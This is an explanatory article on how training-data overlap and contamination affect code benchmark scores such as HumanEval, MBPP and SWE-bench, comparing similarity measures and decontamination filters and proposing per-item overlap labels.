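# Reporting novelty, overlap and contamination alongside code benchmark scores

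## Code benchmarks, training data and the terms used

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems that researchers use to compare language models, the AI systems that generate text and code. Every problem comes with automatic tests, and a model's score is the share of problems for which its code passes them. The score becomes hard to interpret if the problems or their solutions were in the model's training data, the text it learned from. A well-known example involves GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The engineer Horace He tested it on some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones.

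GPT-4's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends, is September 2021, though the data includes a small amount of later material. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a newsletter essay on He's result, narrowed the drop in performance to a period of about a week. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before September 5, 2021, but none from after September 12. It also produced a link to a problem's contest when given only the problem's title, though it had no internet access.

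Ten problems is a tiny sample, but later work makes it unlikely that greater difficulty explains the lower scores on newer problems. *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023) found a steep drop after September 2021 across all difficulty levels and problem types. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) took 8,116 Codeforces problems and counted how often each was mentioned in public repositories (project folders of code with their history) on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. For problems from before the cutoff, which GPT-4 could have seen in training, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of that count went with 4.5% higher odds that GPT-4's code passed a test case, with difficulty held fixed. For later problems, the odds ratio was 1.000, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.986 to 1.014. That interval excludes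 the earlier 4.5% increase, so the smaller number of recent problems does not explain the change. The count is a rough proxy because it picks up a problem's name and not its solution, and Roberts and colleagues do not rule out an unmeasured third factor.

Accounts differ on what OpenAI had claimed. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) says that the company reported a state-of-the-art Codeforces result and denied contamination. According to the newsletter AI Snake Oil, the published result used recent problems and was very poor. If the newsletter is right, He's comparison does not discredit the published Codeforces score, but it shows how good GPT-4 would have looked on old problems.

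### How a code benchmark works

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, to test an OpenAI model named Codex. One item (one problem in a benchmark) asks for a function called incr_list. The model receives the function's name and a description in plain English: return the list with every element increased by 1. Two worked examples follow, one of which turns [1, 2, 3] into [2, 3, 4]. The model has to write the body of the function, and a single line is enough:

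`return [i + 1 for i in l]`

The benchmark's software then runs the code against unit tests, which call the function with chosen inputs and check the outputs. HumanEval averages 7.7 tests per item. Each item also comes with a reference solution, a correct program written by a person. The software does not compare the model's text with this solution, because many different programs do the same job and a text comparison would mark most of them wrong.

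A model can make several attempts at an item, so a pass rate needs a statement of how many. The usual form is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n attempts per item, counting the c correct ones, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all wrong. With ten attempts of which three are correct, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The benchmark score is the average over items. For Codex it was 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred.

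(The average hides a lot. The largest Codex model passed incr_list on 90% of single attempts, and passed an item about decoding a scrambled string on 0.5% of them. If a model has memorized the answers to a few hard items, the average goes up just as it would from a small gain in skill across the board.)

MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) works in much the same way. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers write 974 items, each with a problem statement (usually one sentence), a reference solution and three tests. One item asks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse, which is true of 73, since twice 37 is 74. With MBPP, the model gets the three tests along with the problem.

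A pass means only that the code met the given tests. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) ran HumanEval solutions on a larger set of tests, almost all pass rates fell, with pass@1 dropping by up to 19.3%. A score can therefore be too high because the benchmark has too few tests, whatever the training data contained.

Repository-level benchmarks set tasks in a whole software project rather than a single function. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They selected the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

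One of them comes from matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. A user had reported that an option called sharey, which makes neighboring charts share an axis, accepted True and False but raised an error for 1 and 0. The task has four parts:

- the issue, meaning the user's report with a two-line example that triggers the error;
- the repository, as it stood just before the fix;
- the gold patch, which is the reference solution for a task of this kind: the developers' own change, which treats any value that is not a piece of text as a yes or a no;
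- the tests, one of which fails before the fix and passes after it, and 39 of which pass both before and after.

The model receives the issue and the repository, but not the gold patch or the tests, and must write its own patch. Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, solved this task by adding 1 and 0 to the accepted values, a narrower change than the developers made. Scoring is all or nothing, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one older test counts the same as no patch at all, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

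Most of the difficulty comes from the size of the project. The average SWE-bench repository has 438,000 lines of code, and the average gold patch adds or removes 33 lines.

### Why public code ends up in benchmarks and in training data

Benchmark builders need realistic problems with known solutions, which programmers publish in a few large public places. Companies that train code models collect their data from the same places. Codex, for example, was trained on 159 gigabytes of Python code from 54 million GitHub repositories. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand because more than ten public repositories already held solutions to Codeforces problems, which another benchmark of the time had reused. They add that writing a problem by hand does not guarantee that it is new. The MBPP crowdworkers were allowed to consult the internet, and Austin and colleagues accept that some of what the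 workers consulted may also have been in the training data.

SWE-bench takes its problems directly from public projects. Jimenez and colleagues chose popular projects because they tend to be better maintained and have more tests, which presumably also makes their code attractive as training data. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many model developers train on these repositories, and the company has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked set of 500 of the tasks. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before 2023 with tasks from that year and found little difference for most models. Claude 2, for example, solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. With so few tasks solved, any effect of training on the older ones would have been hard to detect.

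Zhang and colleagues point out that the designer of a test used to fix both the training set and the test set, and could keep them apart. Now the model's developer chooses the training data, often without releasing it, and someone else writes the test and often does release it. They list three ways test material can get into training data. A developer's web crawler may collect the published benchmark, the benchmark may consist of material that was already public, or a company may store the questions that outsiders send to its model during testing and train a later model on them. Hand-written items avoid the second problem but not the other two, so HumanEval could have been new to Codex in 2021 but not to any later model.

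### Similarity, overlap, contamination and novelty

Writers in this field often use four common terms interchangeably. To tell them apart, it helps to ask what each one describes. In the definitions below, a corpus is the text and code used to train a model.

| Term | Belongs to | Definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity | a pair of texts or programs | the number that a stated measure gives to the pair |
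| Overlap | a benchmark and a corpus | the extent to which the benchmark's items, or close matches to them, appear in the corpus |
| Contamination | a model | exposure of that model to evaluation material in a way that can change its score |
| Novelty | an item, relative to a corpus and a measure | the corpus holds no match for the item above a stated similarity |

How similar two programs appear depends on the measure. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) scored the similarity of pairs of programs from 0 to 100, both by counting the edits needed to turn one text into the other and by comparing the programs' grammatical structure. One MBPP item asks for the smallest number of squares that add up to a given number. Its reference solution has a near-copy in the Stack, a large public corpus of source code.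 The pair scores 91 on edits but 0 on structure because most of the copy has been turned into comments, which a computer ignores.

Overlap and novelty are both defined by similarity and a threshold t. An item's score is its highest similarity to anything in the corpus. If that score is t or lower, the item is novel relative to this corpus, measure and threshold. If it is above t, the item counts toward the overlap. The overlapping and novel shares of items therefore add up to 100%, and both depend on t. In Riddell and colleagues' search of the Stack, 18.9% of HumanEval's reference solutions had a perfect match, 39.6% had a match above 90 and 63.4% had one above 80. (The Stack's developers had already tried to remove HumanEval and MBPP from it, a step known as decontamination.) A reported overlap of 40% between a benchmark and a corpus is therefore hard to interpret without the measure and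 threshold used.

That calculation doesn't involve a model. Contamination also requires that a particular model was exposed to the matching material and that the exposure can change its score. Much of the literature uses the term more loosely. Riddell and colleagues use "contamination" for benchmark data appearing in training data, which is overlap with the model's own corpus. Roberts and colleagues use it for exposure to similar or identical examples, whether or not the exposure matters. They do distinguish it from memorization, which they define as being able to get a model to output exact or near-exact copies of its training data. Contamination doesn't require memorization, because a model might learn enough from a published solution to choose the right approach without being able to recite a line of it.

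### Four cases that test the definitions

A benchmark item can appear word for word in a corpus without contaminating a model that was never trained on that corpus. Riddell and colleagues found perfect matches for 20.8% of MBPP's reference solutions in the Stack, but for only 3.6% in the Pile, an older corpus of mixed text and code. The research group EleutherAI trained its Pythia models only on the Pile. An item with a match in the Stack but none in the Pile is therefore novel relative to the Pile but not to the Stack, and the copy in the Stack cannot have contaminated Pythia. Quoting 20.8% as the figure for Pythia would overstate the measured overlap almost sixfold. The 3.6% may itself be too low, because the search covered only the part of the Pile that came from GitHub, and a solution could appear elsewhere in it. When developers keep a model's training data secret, outsiders can measure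 overlap only with some other corpus, and have to guess how much of that corpus the training data included.

The next example is an MBPP item that asks for a function to check whether all the numbers in a collection are different. The reference solution removes the duplicates and checks whether the length has changed. The Stack contains a function named is_simple that does the same with something its author called a graph, and the two score 93 on structural similarity. With a threshold of 90, the item counts toward the overlap and is not novel. But the code need not have been copied, because there are few natural ways to write this function and two programmers working independently will produce nearly the same text. Austin and colleagues said of their own benchmark that a task like reversing a string will surely be in the training data in some form.

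The definition doesn't clearly settle whether a model trained on is_simple is contaminated. The function solves the same problem, and training on it may well help. But anyone who learns Python learns this idiom, and a benchmark of basic Python is supposed to reward knowing it. For a program this short, it may not be possible to separate having seen the solution from knowing the idiom. A high similarity score is weaker evidence of copying when the program is short, and half of MBPP's reference solutions have five lines or fewer.

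The third case reuses an old algorithm in a new story. Suppose the item about squares is rewritten so that a shop sells square paving slabs with sides of 1, 2, 3 feet and so on, and a customer wants to know the fewest slabs whose areas total exactly n square feet. The new statement shares hardly a phrase with the original, but the old solution still works line for line. The item is therefore novel if one compares problem statements, but not if one compares solutions. The old solution is a semantic duplicate, meaning training text that poses or solves the same problem in different words or code, whereas an exact duplicate repeats the item verbatim up to formatting. A search for matching strings in the problem statement would miss the old solution. AI Snake Oil similarly objected that OpenAI's own check for GPT-4, which looked for three random 50-character stretches of each test question, finds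 nothing if the names and numbers are changed.

A model that trained on the original problem has been exposed to the answer, and if the exposure helps, the definition counts this as contamination. A fair objection is that the model still had to recognize the old problem inside the new story, which human contestants get credit for doing. Which view is right depends on what the score is used to claim. A pass is decent evidence that the model can apply a known algorithm to an unfamiliar description, but poor evidence that it could have devised the algorithm.

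Even in the last case, where a user reports a bug after the model's training cutoff, the task may not be novel, because many fixes repeat older code. Jimenez and colleagues write that testing on such issues ensures that the solution was not in the training corpus. This is true of the exact patch, which did not exist when training ended, provided that the cutoff is strict. GPT-4's was not quite strict. One SWE-bench task comes from Sphinx, a documentation generator that ignored a formatting setting in the "Other Parameters" section. The gold patch made the function for that section do what the function for the ordinary parameters section already did. If the bug had been reported after a model's cutoff, the patch would have been new by date, but a near-copy of its content would already have been public for some time. The task may therefore not be novel relative to a corpus that contains the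 earlier Sphinx code, if novelty is measured by comparing lines of code.

It would still be odd to call this contamination, because the older function is part of the repository that the model receives with the task, and a good engineer would find it and follow it. A close match does not make a task easy, either. In the attempt that Jimenez and colleagues describe, the model was given the whole file and edited the right function, but failed because it left out the check of the setting.

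### Three routes of exposure

The cases so far concern training, but a model can also encounter evaluation material during the test itself. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, distinguish three routes of exposure. In training-time exposure, the tasks or their solutions were public early enough to enter the training data. In evaluation-time retrieval, the system under test can look up the solutions while it works. In pipeline or scaffold leakage, the harness (the software that gives the model its tasks and scores the results) makes solution or test information available to the model. Each route requires different evidence, and an overlap figure for a training corpus is relevant only to training-time exposure.

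An open route makes a leak possible but does not prove that one occurred. Yang and colleagues audited nine benchmark setups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents, for all three routes. They called a route closed only when the evidence was complete, and treated missing evidence as unknown. None of the 27 assessments came out as closed. They confirmed leaks in four setups, all through the harness, which no search of training data would have found. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) sets three conditions for a passing score to support a claim about capability: the solution must be independent of exposure both before and during the task, the benchmark must resemble the work in question, and its tests must reject wrong code.

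### The three proposals

Three proposals aim to show how much of a score could come from familiar material. The first is to label each benchmark item with its similarity to the closest known code. The second is to report the score on a novelty-filtered subset, which excludes items with close matches or signs of memorization. The third, which Zhang and colleagues defend, is for developers to publish the overlap between their training data and a benchmark whenever they publish a score on it.

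## Measuring how similar two programs are

All three proposals need a number for how alike two programs or two problem statements are, and the measures in use often disagree, even about one-line functions. One MBPP item asks for the smallest number in a list. Riddell and colleagues print its reference solution next to a function that they found in the Stack:

`def smallest_num(xs): return min(xs)`

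`def smallest(l): return min(l)`

In Python, min finds the smallest value, so the two functions do the same thing and differ only in their names. Their similarity ranges from 0 to 100% across the measures below.

### Matching words and characters

Developers who search their training data for benchmark items mostly look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) lists the checks that developers disclosed for nine model releases. They used n-grams for seven of the releases, with n between 10 and 20 where they reported it. For four of the seven, including OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), they chose n = 13.

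If every name and punctuation mark counts as a word, each of the two functions has 11 words, so neither contains a run of 13 and there is nothing to match. With runs of three, each function has nine runs, eight of them different. The functions share three:

- `) : return`
- `: return min`
- `return min (`

That is an overlap of 3 in 8, or 37.5%. Every other run contains a name that differs.

Renaming a variable reduces measured overlap more when the runs are longer. A program of L words has L − 12 runs of 13 consecutive words, and changing one word alters up to 13 of them. If a variable appears at least once in every 13 consecutive words, as many do in short functions, renaming it leaves no shared runs.

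Short texts can also cause false alarms, because the usual rule is to compare the whole text when it has fewer than 13 words. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) applied this rule to a benchmark for 1C, a business-software platform with its own programming language. In one part of the benchmark, the rule flagged 22.83% of items, although no item's code had an exact copy in the training set. All 46 questions with an exact match were generic titles of at most 12 words, such as "Copy an array". *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes a filter that deals with this by giving rare 8-grams more weight than common ones and requiring a closer match for short items. According to the report, the filter still cannot find paraphrased or translated items.

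OpenAI's check for GPT-4, which looks for three random 50-character stretches, would not match the two functions either, because the longest stretch they share, `): return min(`, has 14 characters. In longer texts, the check usually still finds a copy with an isolated edit. Suppose the training data contains a copy of a 500-character problem statement with one character changed in the middle. The original has 451 possible 50-character stretches, and 50 of them include the changed position. A random stretch therefore misses the copy 11% of the time, and if one matching stretch is enough, the check misses it about once in 700 tries. But if somebody changes one character in every 50, no stretch matches.

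MinHash is a shortcut for comparing very large collections of texts. It estimates the Jaccard similarity of two sets of n-grams, A and B, which is the number of n-grams in both divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For the two functions and runs of three words, J is 3/13, or 0.23. MinHash avoids computing J for every pair of documents. It passes each n-gram through a hash function, which turns it into an effectively random number, and keeps only the smallest number for each text. Every n-gram in either text is equally likely to have the smallest number of all, and the two minimums agree exactly when that n-gram is in both texts, so the chance that they agree is J. With 128 hash functions, the minimums would agree for about 30 of them. Spiesberger and colleagues test MinHash with a cut-off of 0.8, far above the J of this pair.

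Jaccard similarity also depends heavily on length. If a programmer pastes a solution with 40 n-grams into a file that ends up with 1,000, J is only 0.04, even though the copy is perfect. For this reason, Riddell and colleagues compared each reference solution with every stretch of training text of the same length instead of with whole files.

For that comparison they used the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Getting from the first function to the second takes eight:

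- deleting `_num`, which takes four;
- turning `xs` into `l`, which takes two (delete the x, replace the s), in each of two places.

At least eight edits are needed, because the text must gain two l's and still end up six characters shorter. RapidFuzz's *levenshtein_normalized_distance* (2026) divides the number of edits by the length of the longer text, which gives a distance of 8/36 and a similarity of 78 out of 100.

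Another common formula allows only insertions and deletions, so a substitution counts as two edits. The `ratio` function in RapidFuzz, the library that Riddell and colleagues used, works this way. The distance is then 10, which is about 15% of the combined length of 66 characters, so the similarity is 85. With a threshold of 80, the pair matches under this formula but not under the first. Riddell and colleagues say that they normalized by the lengths of both texts, which fits this second formula better, but they do not name the function they called.

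Unrelated programs can also score as high as 70. One MBPP item asks whether two lists have an element in common, and a function that tallies recipe ingredients scores 70 against the item's reference solution. Riddell and colleagues say that programs scoring about 70 are typically no longer similar. Python programs share keywords, indentation and punctuation, and a search through gigabytes of text will find the stretch where these match best.

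### Comparing program structure

Dolos, a tool that teachers use to detect copied homework, avoids the problem of renamed variables by comparing syntax trees. A syntax tree records how a program's parts fit together grammatically, such as that a function has one parameter and returns the result of a call. Dolos converts each program's tree to a sequence of part types, leaving out the names. It then cuts each sequence into overlapping runs of k parts and measures how many runs the two programs share. The two functions for the smallest number have identical sequences, so they score 100.

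Dropping the details also makes some quite different programs look alike. One MBPP item asks for the last digit of a number, and its reference solution returns `n % 10`, the remainder after dividing by ten. Dolos gives a score of 100 to a function that returns `b << 1`, which doubles a number. Both functions apply an operation to a variable and a constant, and the type of operation evidently doesn't affect the score. Another item asks how many numbers in a list are positive. A function that counts the numbers that are zero or less scores 100, while one that counts positive values in a slightly different data structure scores 73.

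Riddell and colleagues use two pairs of programs to argue for combining text and structure. One is the sums-of-squares solution and its commented-out copy, which score 91 on edit distance but 0 on structure. The other is the check for whether all numbers are different and its renamed counterpart, is_simple, which score 79 for text and 93 for structure. (The Stack function returns 1.0 and 0.0 where the reference solution returns True and False, which is presumably why the structural score is not 100.)

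Their rule is to take the higher score:

S(p, p*) = max(S_text(p, p*), S_structure(p, p*))

where p* is the reference solution and p is a program from the corpus. Both pairs then count as matches at a threshold of 90. A plain average would give 45.5 for the commented-out copy and 86 for the renamed function, and so would miss both. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), which compares patches that a model wrote in separate attempts, uses a weighted average, with 0.4 for the syntax tree and 0.3 each for edit distance and line-by-line word overlap. Under those weights, a copy with a structural score of 0 could never get more than 60.

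Because one high score is enough, taking the maximum keeps the false alarms of both measures. The function that doubles a number counts as a perfect match for the last-digit item, so Riddell and colleagues class that item's solution as seen in training. They list 17 MBPP items with ten or more perfect matches in the Stack and print one match for each. At least three of the printed matches compute something different from the reference solution. Another is a function named mean that apparently only adds up a list, probably because the search window cut off the division.

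Riddell and colleagues report that 18.9% of HumanEval's solutions have a perfect match in the Stack. That figure is probably too high if a match is supposed to mean that the corpus contains the solution. For example, one HumanEval item asks how often the digit 7 appears in multiples of 11 and 13 below a given number, but its listed perfect match is part of an ordinary FizzBuzz program, a beginner's exercise about multiples of 3 and 5. Riddell and colleagues acknowledge false positives but do not estimate their number.

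The rule can also miss matches. To save computing time, Riddell and colleagues ran Dolos only on the 500 programs closest to each solution by edit distance, so a copy with most of its identifiers renamed may never have received a structural score. They also searched for only one correct solution per item.

Results from two studies may not be directly comparable even when both cite the same method. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) checked their training data against their benchmark and found that at most 1.7% of the benchmark's preferred programs had a match above 80. They contrast this with the Stack, where Riddell and colleagues found matches above 80 for 50.8% of MBPP and 63.4% of HumanEval. However, Liu and colleagues used only edit distance, while the Stack figures use the higher of two scores. Including a second score can only raise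 the result, so part of the contrast comes from the method. The gap is large enough that some of it very likely reflects a real difference in overlap.

Plagiarism detection gives some idea of which measures work best in general. Ebrahim and Joy (2026), in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, tested seven measures on pairs of Java programs that included known cases of copying. They graded each case by how well the copier had disguised it, from level 1 (changed comments and spacing) to level 6 (rewritten decision logic). Every measure did worse from level 4 onward, where the copier reorganizes functions. Dolos ranked the pairs best overall when the other measures received the raw code. After the researchers removed comments, extra spacing and import lines, it was overtaken by CrystalBLEU, an n-gram measure that first discards the most frequent n-grams so that shared boilerplate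 doesn't count.

Removing comments usually makes sense, but it would have deleted the copied solution to the sums-of-squares item, which was in a comment. Students get no marks for commented-out code, but a language model can learn from it just as well as from the rest of its training data.

### Embeddings and language-model judges

None of these measures can recognize a problem that somebody has rewritten from scratch. Embeddings are an attempt to do so. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with related meanings tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

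cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For example, the vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a cosine of 0.8. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

A given cosine similarity does not correspond to a fixed amount of copying. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) checked whether an AI agent's machine-learning code resembled known solutions. The study cut each program into chunks, matched each chunk to the closest one in the other program, and averaged the cosines. Programs written for different tasks had a median score of 0.504 because they used the same language and libraries. The study therefore also reported a version of the score with this background similarity subtracted.

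Spiesberger and colleagues measured how the cosine relates to actual duplication by comparing the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with MBPP and a set of Codeforces problems. For each benchmark item, they sampled from the 0.1% of training texts with the highest cosines and used a language model to identify duplicates. Below a cosine of about 0.35, fewer than 1% were duplicates. The rate climbed steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60–85% above 0.8. A cut-off of 0.8 would therefore still include many texts that aren't duplicates, and would miss the many real duplicates with lower cosines. Embeddings are useful for narrowing down a search, but another method is needed to decide which candidates are duplicates.

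In this study, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, compared each benchmark item with a training text and classified whether they were duplicates and how they were related. A pair counted as duplicates if the tasks were exact matches or equivalent, or if the benchmark task was a special case of the training task (a "subset"). A pair did not count if the training task covered only part of the benchmark task. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then rechecked the flagged pairs.

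To validate the judge, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand and compared their labels with its answers. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs they had labelled exact or equivalent, but it missed 30.4% of the special cases for Codeforces and 16.5% for MBPP. Its false-alarm rate was at most 5.5% in every category of non-duplicates.

These rates come from few examples. The Codeforces figure is 7 misses out of 23 pairs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 51%. The size of the whole sample is also unclear, since the categories in the paper's appendix add up to 219 pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude from the misses that their estimates of duplication are lower bounds. Misses alone don't justify this conclusion, because false alarms raise the estimates when the judge looks at many candidates. Suppose a benchmark item has no duplicate and the judge examines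 100 unrelated texts. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and independent errors, the chance of at least one false duplicate is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The judge made no false alarms on the 46 Codeforces pairs that the researchers had labelled as merely related or unrelated, but that is too few pairs to rule out a rate of 1%. The second judge should remove many of these errors, though the paper gives no separate error rate for it.

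The problem is less serious for MBPP. About 40% of the texts sampled from the top 0.1% were duplicates, so a few false alarms per hundred hardly matter.

Developers have begun to use the same combination on their own training data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models, describes a filter that uses two similarity signals, one of them an embedding, to pick candidates for a language-model judge. The filter removed 20,671 training samples, or 0.09% of the data used in the later stages of training. Those samples matched 6.0% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks checked. Both percentages describe the same matches, so a developer could make the problem look small by reporting only the first.

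### Testing the published filters

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran several published decontamination methods on the duplicates their judges had confirmed. The table gives the share of pairs each method would have removed.

| Method | Codeforces | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50-character match, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-gram match, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Full Olmo 3 pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
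| Full Claude Opus 4.5 pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash with 13-gram matching | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code-clone detection | not run | 0.21% |
| Code embedding, cut-off 0.8 | not run | 0.20% |
| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The best single method removed about 75 of the 1,150 confirmed Codeforces pairs, and all the methods together removed 125. The pipeline for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, probably did worse than the older GPT-3 check because it looks for runs of 20 words instead of 13. The two methods designed for code did no better than the 50-character match on MBPP. They were not run on Codeforces because those samples are mostly ordinary text.

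The table shows the share of duplicates that these filters catch in data that had already been cleaned, not in raw data. The Olmo team had removed benchmark items from its training data, so some of the easiest copies to find were presumably gone. That cleaning was clearly incomplete, since the team's own pipeline still removes 5.83% of the Codeforces pairs. The table also shows that a developer can run every one of these filters, truthfully report having done so, and leave most of the remaining duplicates in place.

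How bad this is depends on what one accepts as a duplicate.

### What counts as the same problem

The word "semantic" causes confusion because papers use it for different things. Riddell and colleagues call their structural score semantic, although it does not distinguish doubling a number from finding its last digit. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the benchmark item, regardless of how the text or the program looks. At least four standards of similarity are in use: the same text, the same program structure, the same algorithm, and a more general task that covers the item.

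Some pairs the judge accepted show how broad the last two can be. One MBPP item is to check whether two lists share an element, and the paired training example is to list all the common elements. The training task is more general, since anyone who has the list can see whether it is empty. Another item is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any substring of a binary string. The judge accepted it as a match for the textbook problem of finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. The textbook algorithm solves the item, but only if the solver thinks to count each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1.

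A third item asks for the volume of a sphere. Its match is a C function that contains the right formula, but dividing the whole number 4 by 3 in C gives 1, so the function returns only three quarters of the volume. The training text therefore contains the same task with a wrong answer.

Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 2,350 confirmed duplicate pairs by the kind of duplication. Adding up the share of pairs in each kind, from the narrowest to the broadest, shows what share would still count as duplicates under each standard.

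| The training text | Codeforces | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| repeats the item almost word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| or rewords or translates it | 27.1% | 30.4% |
| or poses the complementary problem | 28.7% | 34.5% |
| or poses a more general problem | 36.7% | 57.1% |
| or poses a different problem with the same algorithm | 100% | 100% |

Nearly two thirds of the Codeforces pairs count only under the broadest standard. The filters together removed only 10.87% of the Codeforces pairs, but if all of those were near-verbatim copies, the filters caught up to 71% of such copies. String filters can't be expected to find a different problem that needs the same algorithm.

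These are shares of pairs. The share of benchmark items with at least one duplicate may fall more slowly, because an item can have duplicates of several kinds. Under the broad standard, Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one duplicate for every MBPP item and for 75.9% of the Codeforces problems. Riddell and colleagues used a different corpus and a structural measure, and found a perfect match for 20.8% of MBPP. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the definition alone.

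Di, Huang and Zhang (2026) offer a cleaner comparison in *TRACER* because they applied several standards to the same pairs. They took 540 pairs of benchmark and training tasks whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.5, and two of the researchers labelled each pair by hand. They found that 5.4% were functionally identical, meaning their solutions were interchangeable. Another 20.0% were nearly identical, with small changes to the constraints or the format, and 23.7% had different goals but shared the core algorithm. The measured overlap among these pairs is therefore 5.4%, 25.4% or 49.1%, depending only on which of these categories count as overlap.

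Di and colleagues also built a system, TRACER, that uses embeddings and a language-model judge to assign these labels. They compared it with three older methods, including the one from Riddell and colleagues, on the simpler question of whether a pair is contaminated at all. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged pairs that are correct with the share of contaminated pairs that the method finds. With GPT-5 as the judge, TRACER scored 0.92, which Di and colleagues report as 42% to 217% higher than the older methods. This implies that the older methods scored between about 0.29 and 0.65. Calling every pair contaminated would have scored 0.66, so the older methods did no better than that. The comparison is rather unfair to them, though, because it counts a shared algorithm as contamination, while two of the three look for similar words or similar programs.

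A disagreement over whether HumanEval was in StarCoder's training data has a similar cause. Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Fault in our Stars* that StarCoder, which was trained on the Stack, had no contamination from HumanEval. They looked up the original benchmark in the Stack and checked whether the model's answers were clones of the reference solutions. Their clone detector ignores functions of fewer than five lines, while many of the matches that Riddell and colleagues found in the Stack are for one-line solutions such as `return len(string)`. Both findings can be right, because Siddiq and colleagues tested whether the model reproduced longer solutions or had seen the published benchmark, while Riddell and colleagues tested whether similar code existed in the corpus.

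One argument for the broad standard is that training on a different-looking problem with the same solution could raise a score, just as training on a copy would. A narrow standard would miss this by design. Later fine-tuning experiments provide some evidence on whether it happens. However, a good algorithms course consists largely of such duplicates, which is an argument against the broad standard.

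The broad standard is also hard to apply consistently. Spiesberger and colleagues define a duplicate as a problem whose solution is enough to solve the benchmark problem, but they gave the judge looser instructions for Codeforces than for MBPP. For Codeforces, they asked whether seeing the training problem "could help" with the benchmark problem. That question is about the effect on a model, which a measure of overlap should leave open. The 75.9% for Codeforces and the 100% for MBPP therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

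Graded labels, like those of Di and colleagues, seem the better option because readers can decide for themselves how much similarity counts as overlap. But the count also depends on which tasks are excluded. TRACER's last step discards trivial tasks, such as computing a sum or handling a simple list, because they appear in so many tutorials that a match is weak evidence of leakage. Finding the smallest number in a list would very likely be among them, so the two functions at the start of this section would not be counted, even though Dolos gives them a perfect score.

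## Labelling benchmark items with their closest known code

Under the labelling proposal, every benchmark item comes with the closest matches that a search found in a named corpus, so readers can apply their own standard of similarity. Searching a corpus takes a lot of computation, but everyone who later reports a score on the benchmark can reuse the results.

### What a record contains

The task in one MBPP item is to compute the sum n + (n − 2) + (n − 4) and so on, as long as the terms are positive. For n = 6, the answer is 6 + 4 + 2 = 12. The reference solution is a five-line function, sum_series, that returns 0 when n is below 1 and otherwise adds n to its own result for n − 2.

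This item is one of the 17 in MBPP for which Riddell and colleagues found ten or more perfect matches in the Stack. Their paper contains enough information to fill in a record for it.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Corpus and version | The Stack: 60.4 GB of the Python files in StarCoderBase's training data |
| Measure | The higher of edit similarity and Dolos's structural score |
| Best score | 100 |
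| Matches at the threshold | At least 10, with a threshold of 100 |
| Closest match | A function with the same name and the same five lines |
| Part that matched | The reference solution (the search did not cover problem statements) |
| Date of search | 2024 or earlier |

The record needs to include the matching code because scores alone can mislead. The MBPP item about the last digit of a number also has a best score of 100 and at least ten matches, but the match that Riddell and colleagues print for it is a function that doubles a number. These scores don't distinguish it from the series item. For the series item, even the function names are the same, so the item and its match probably have a common source.

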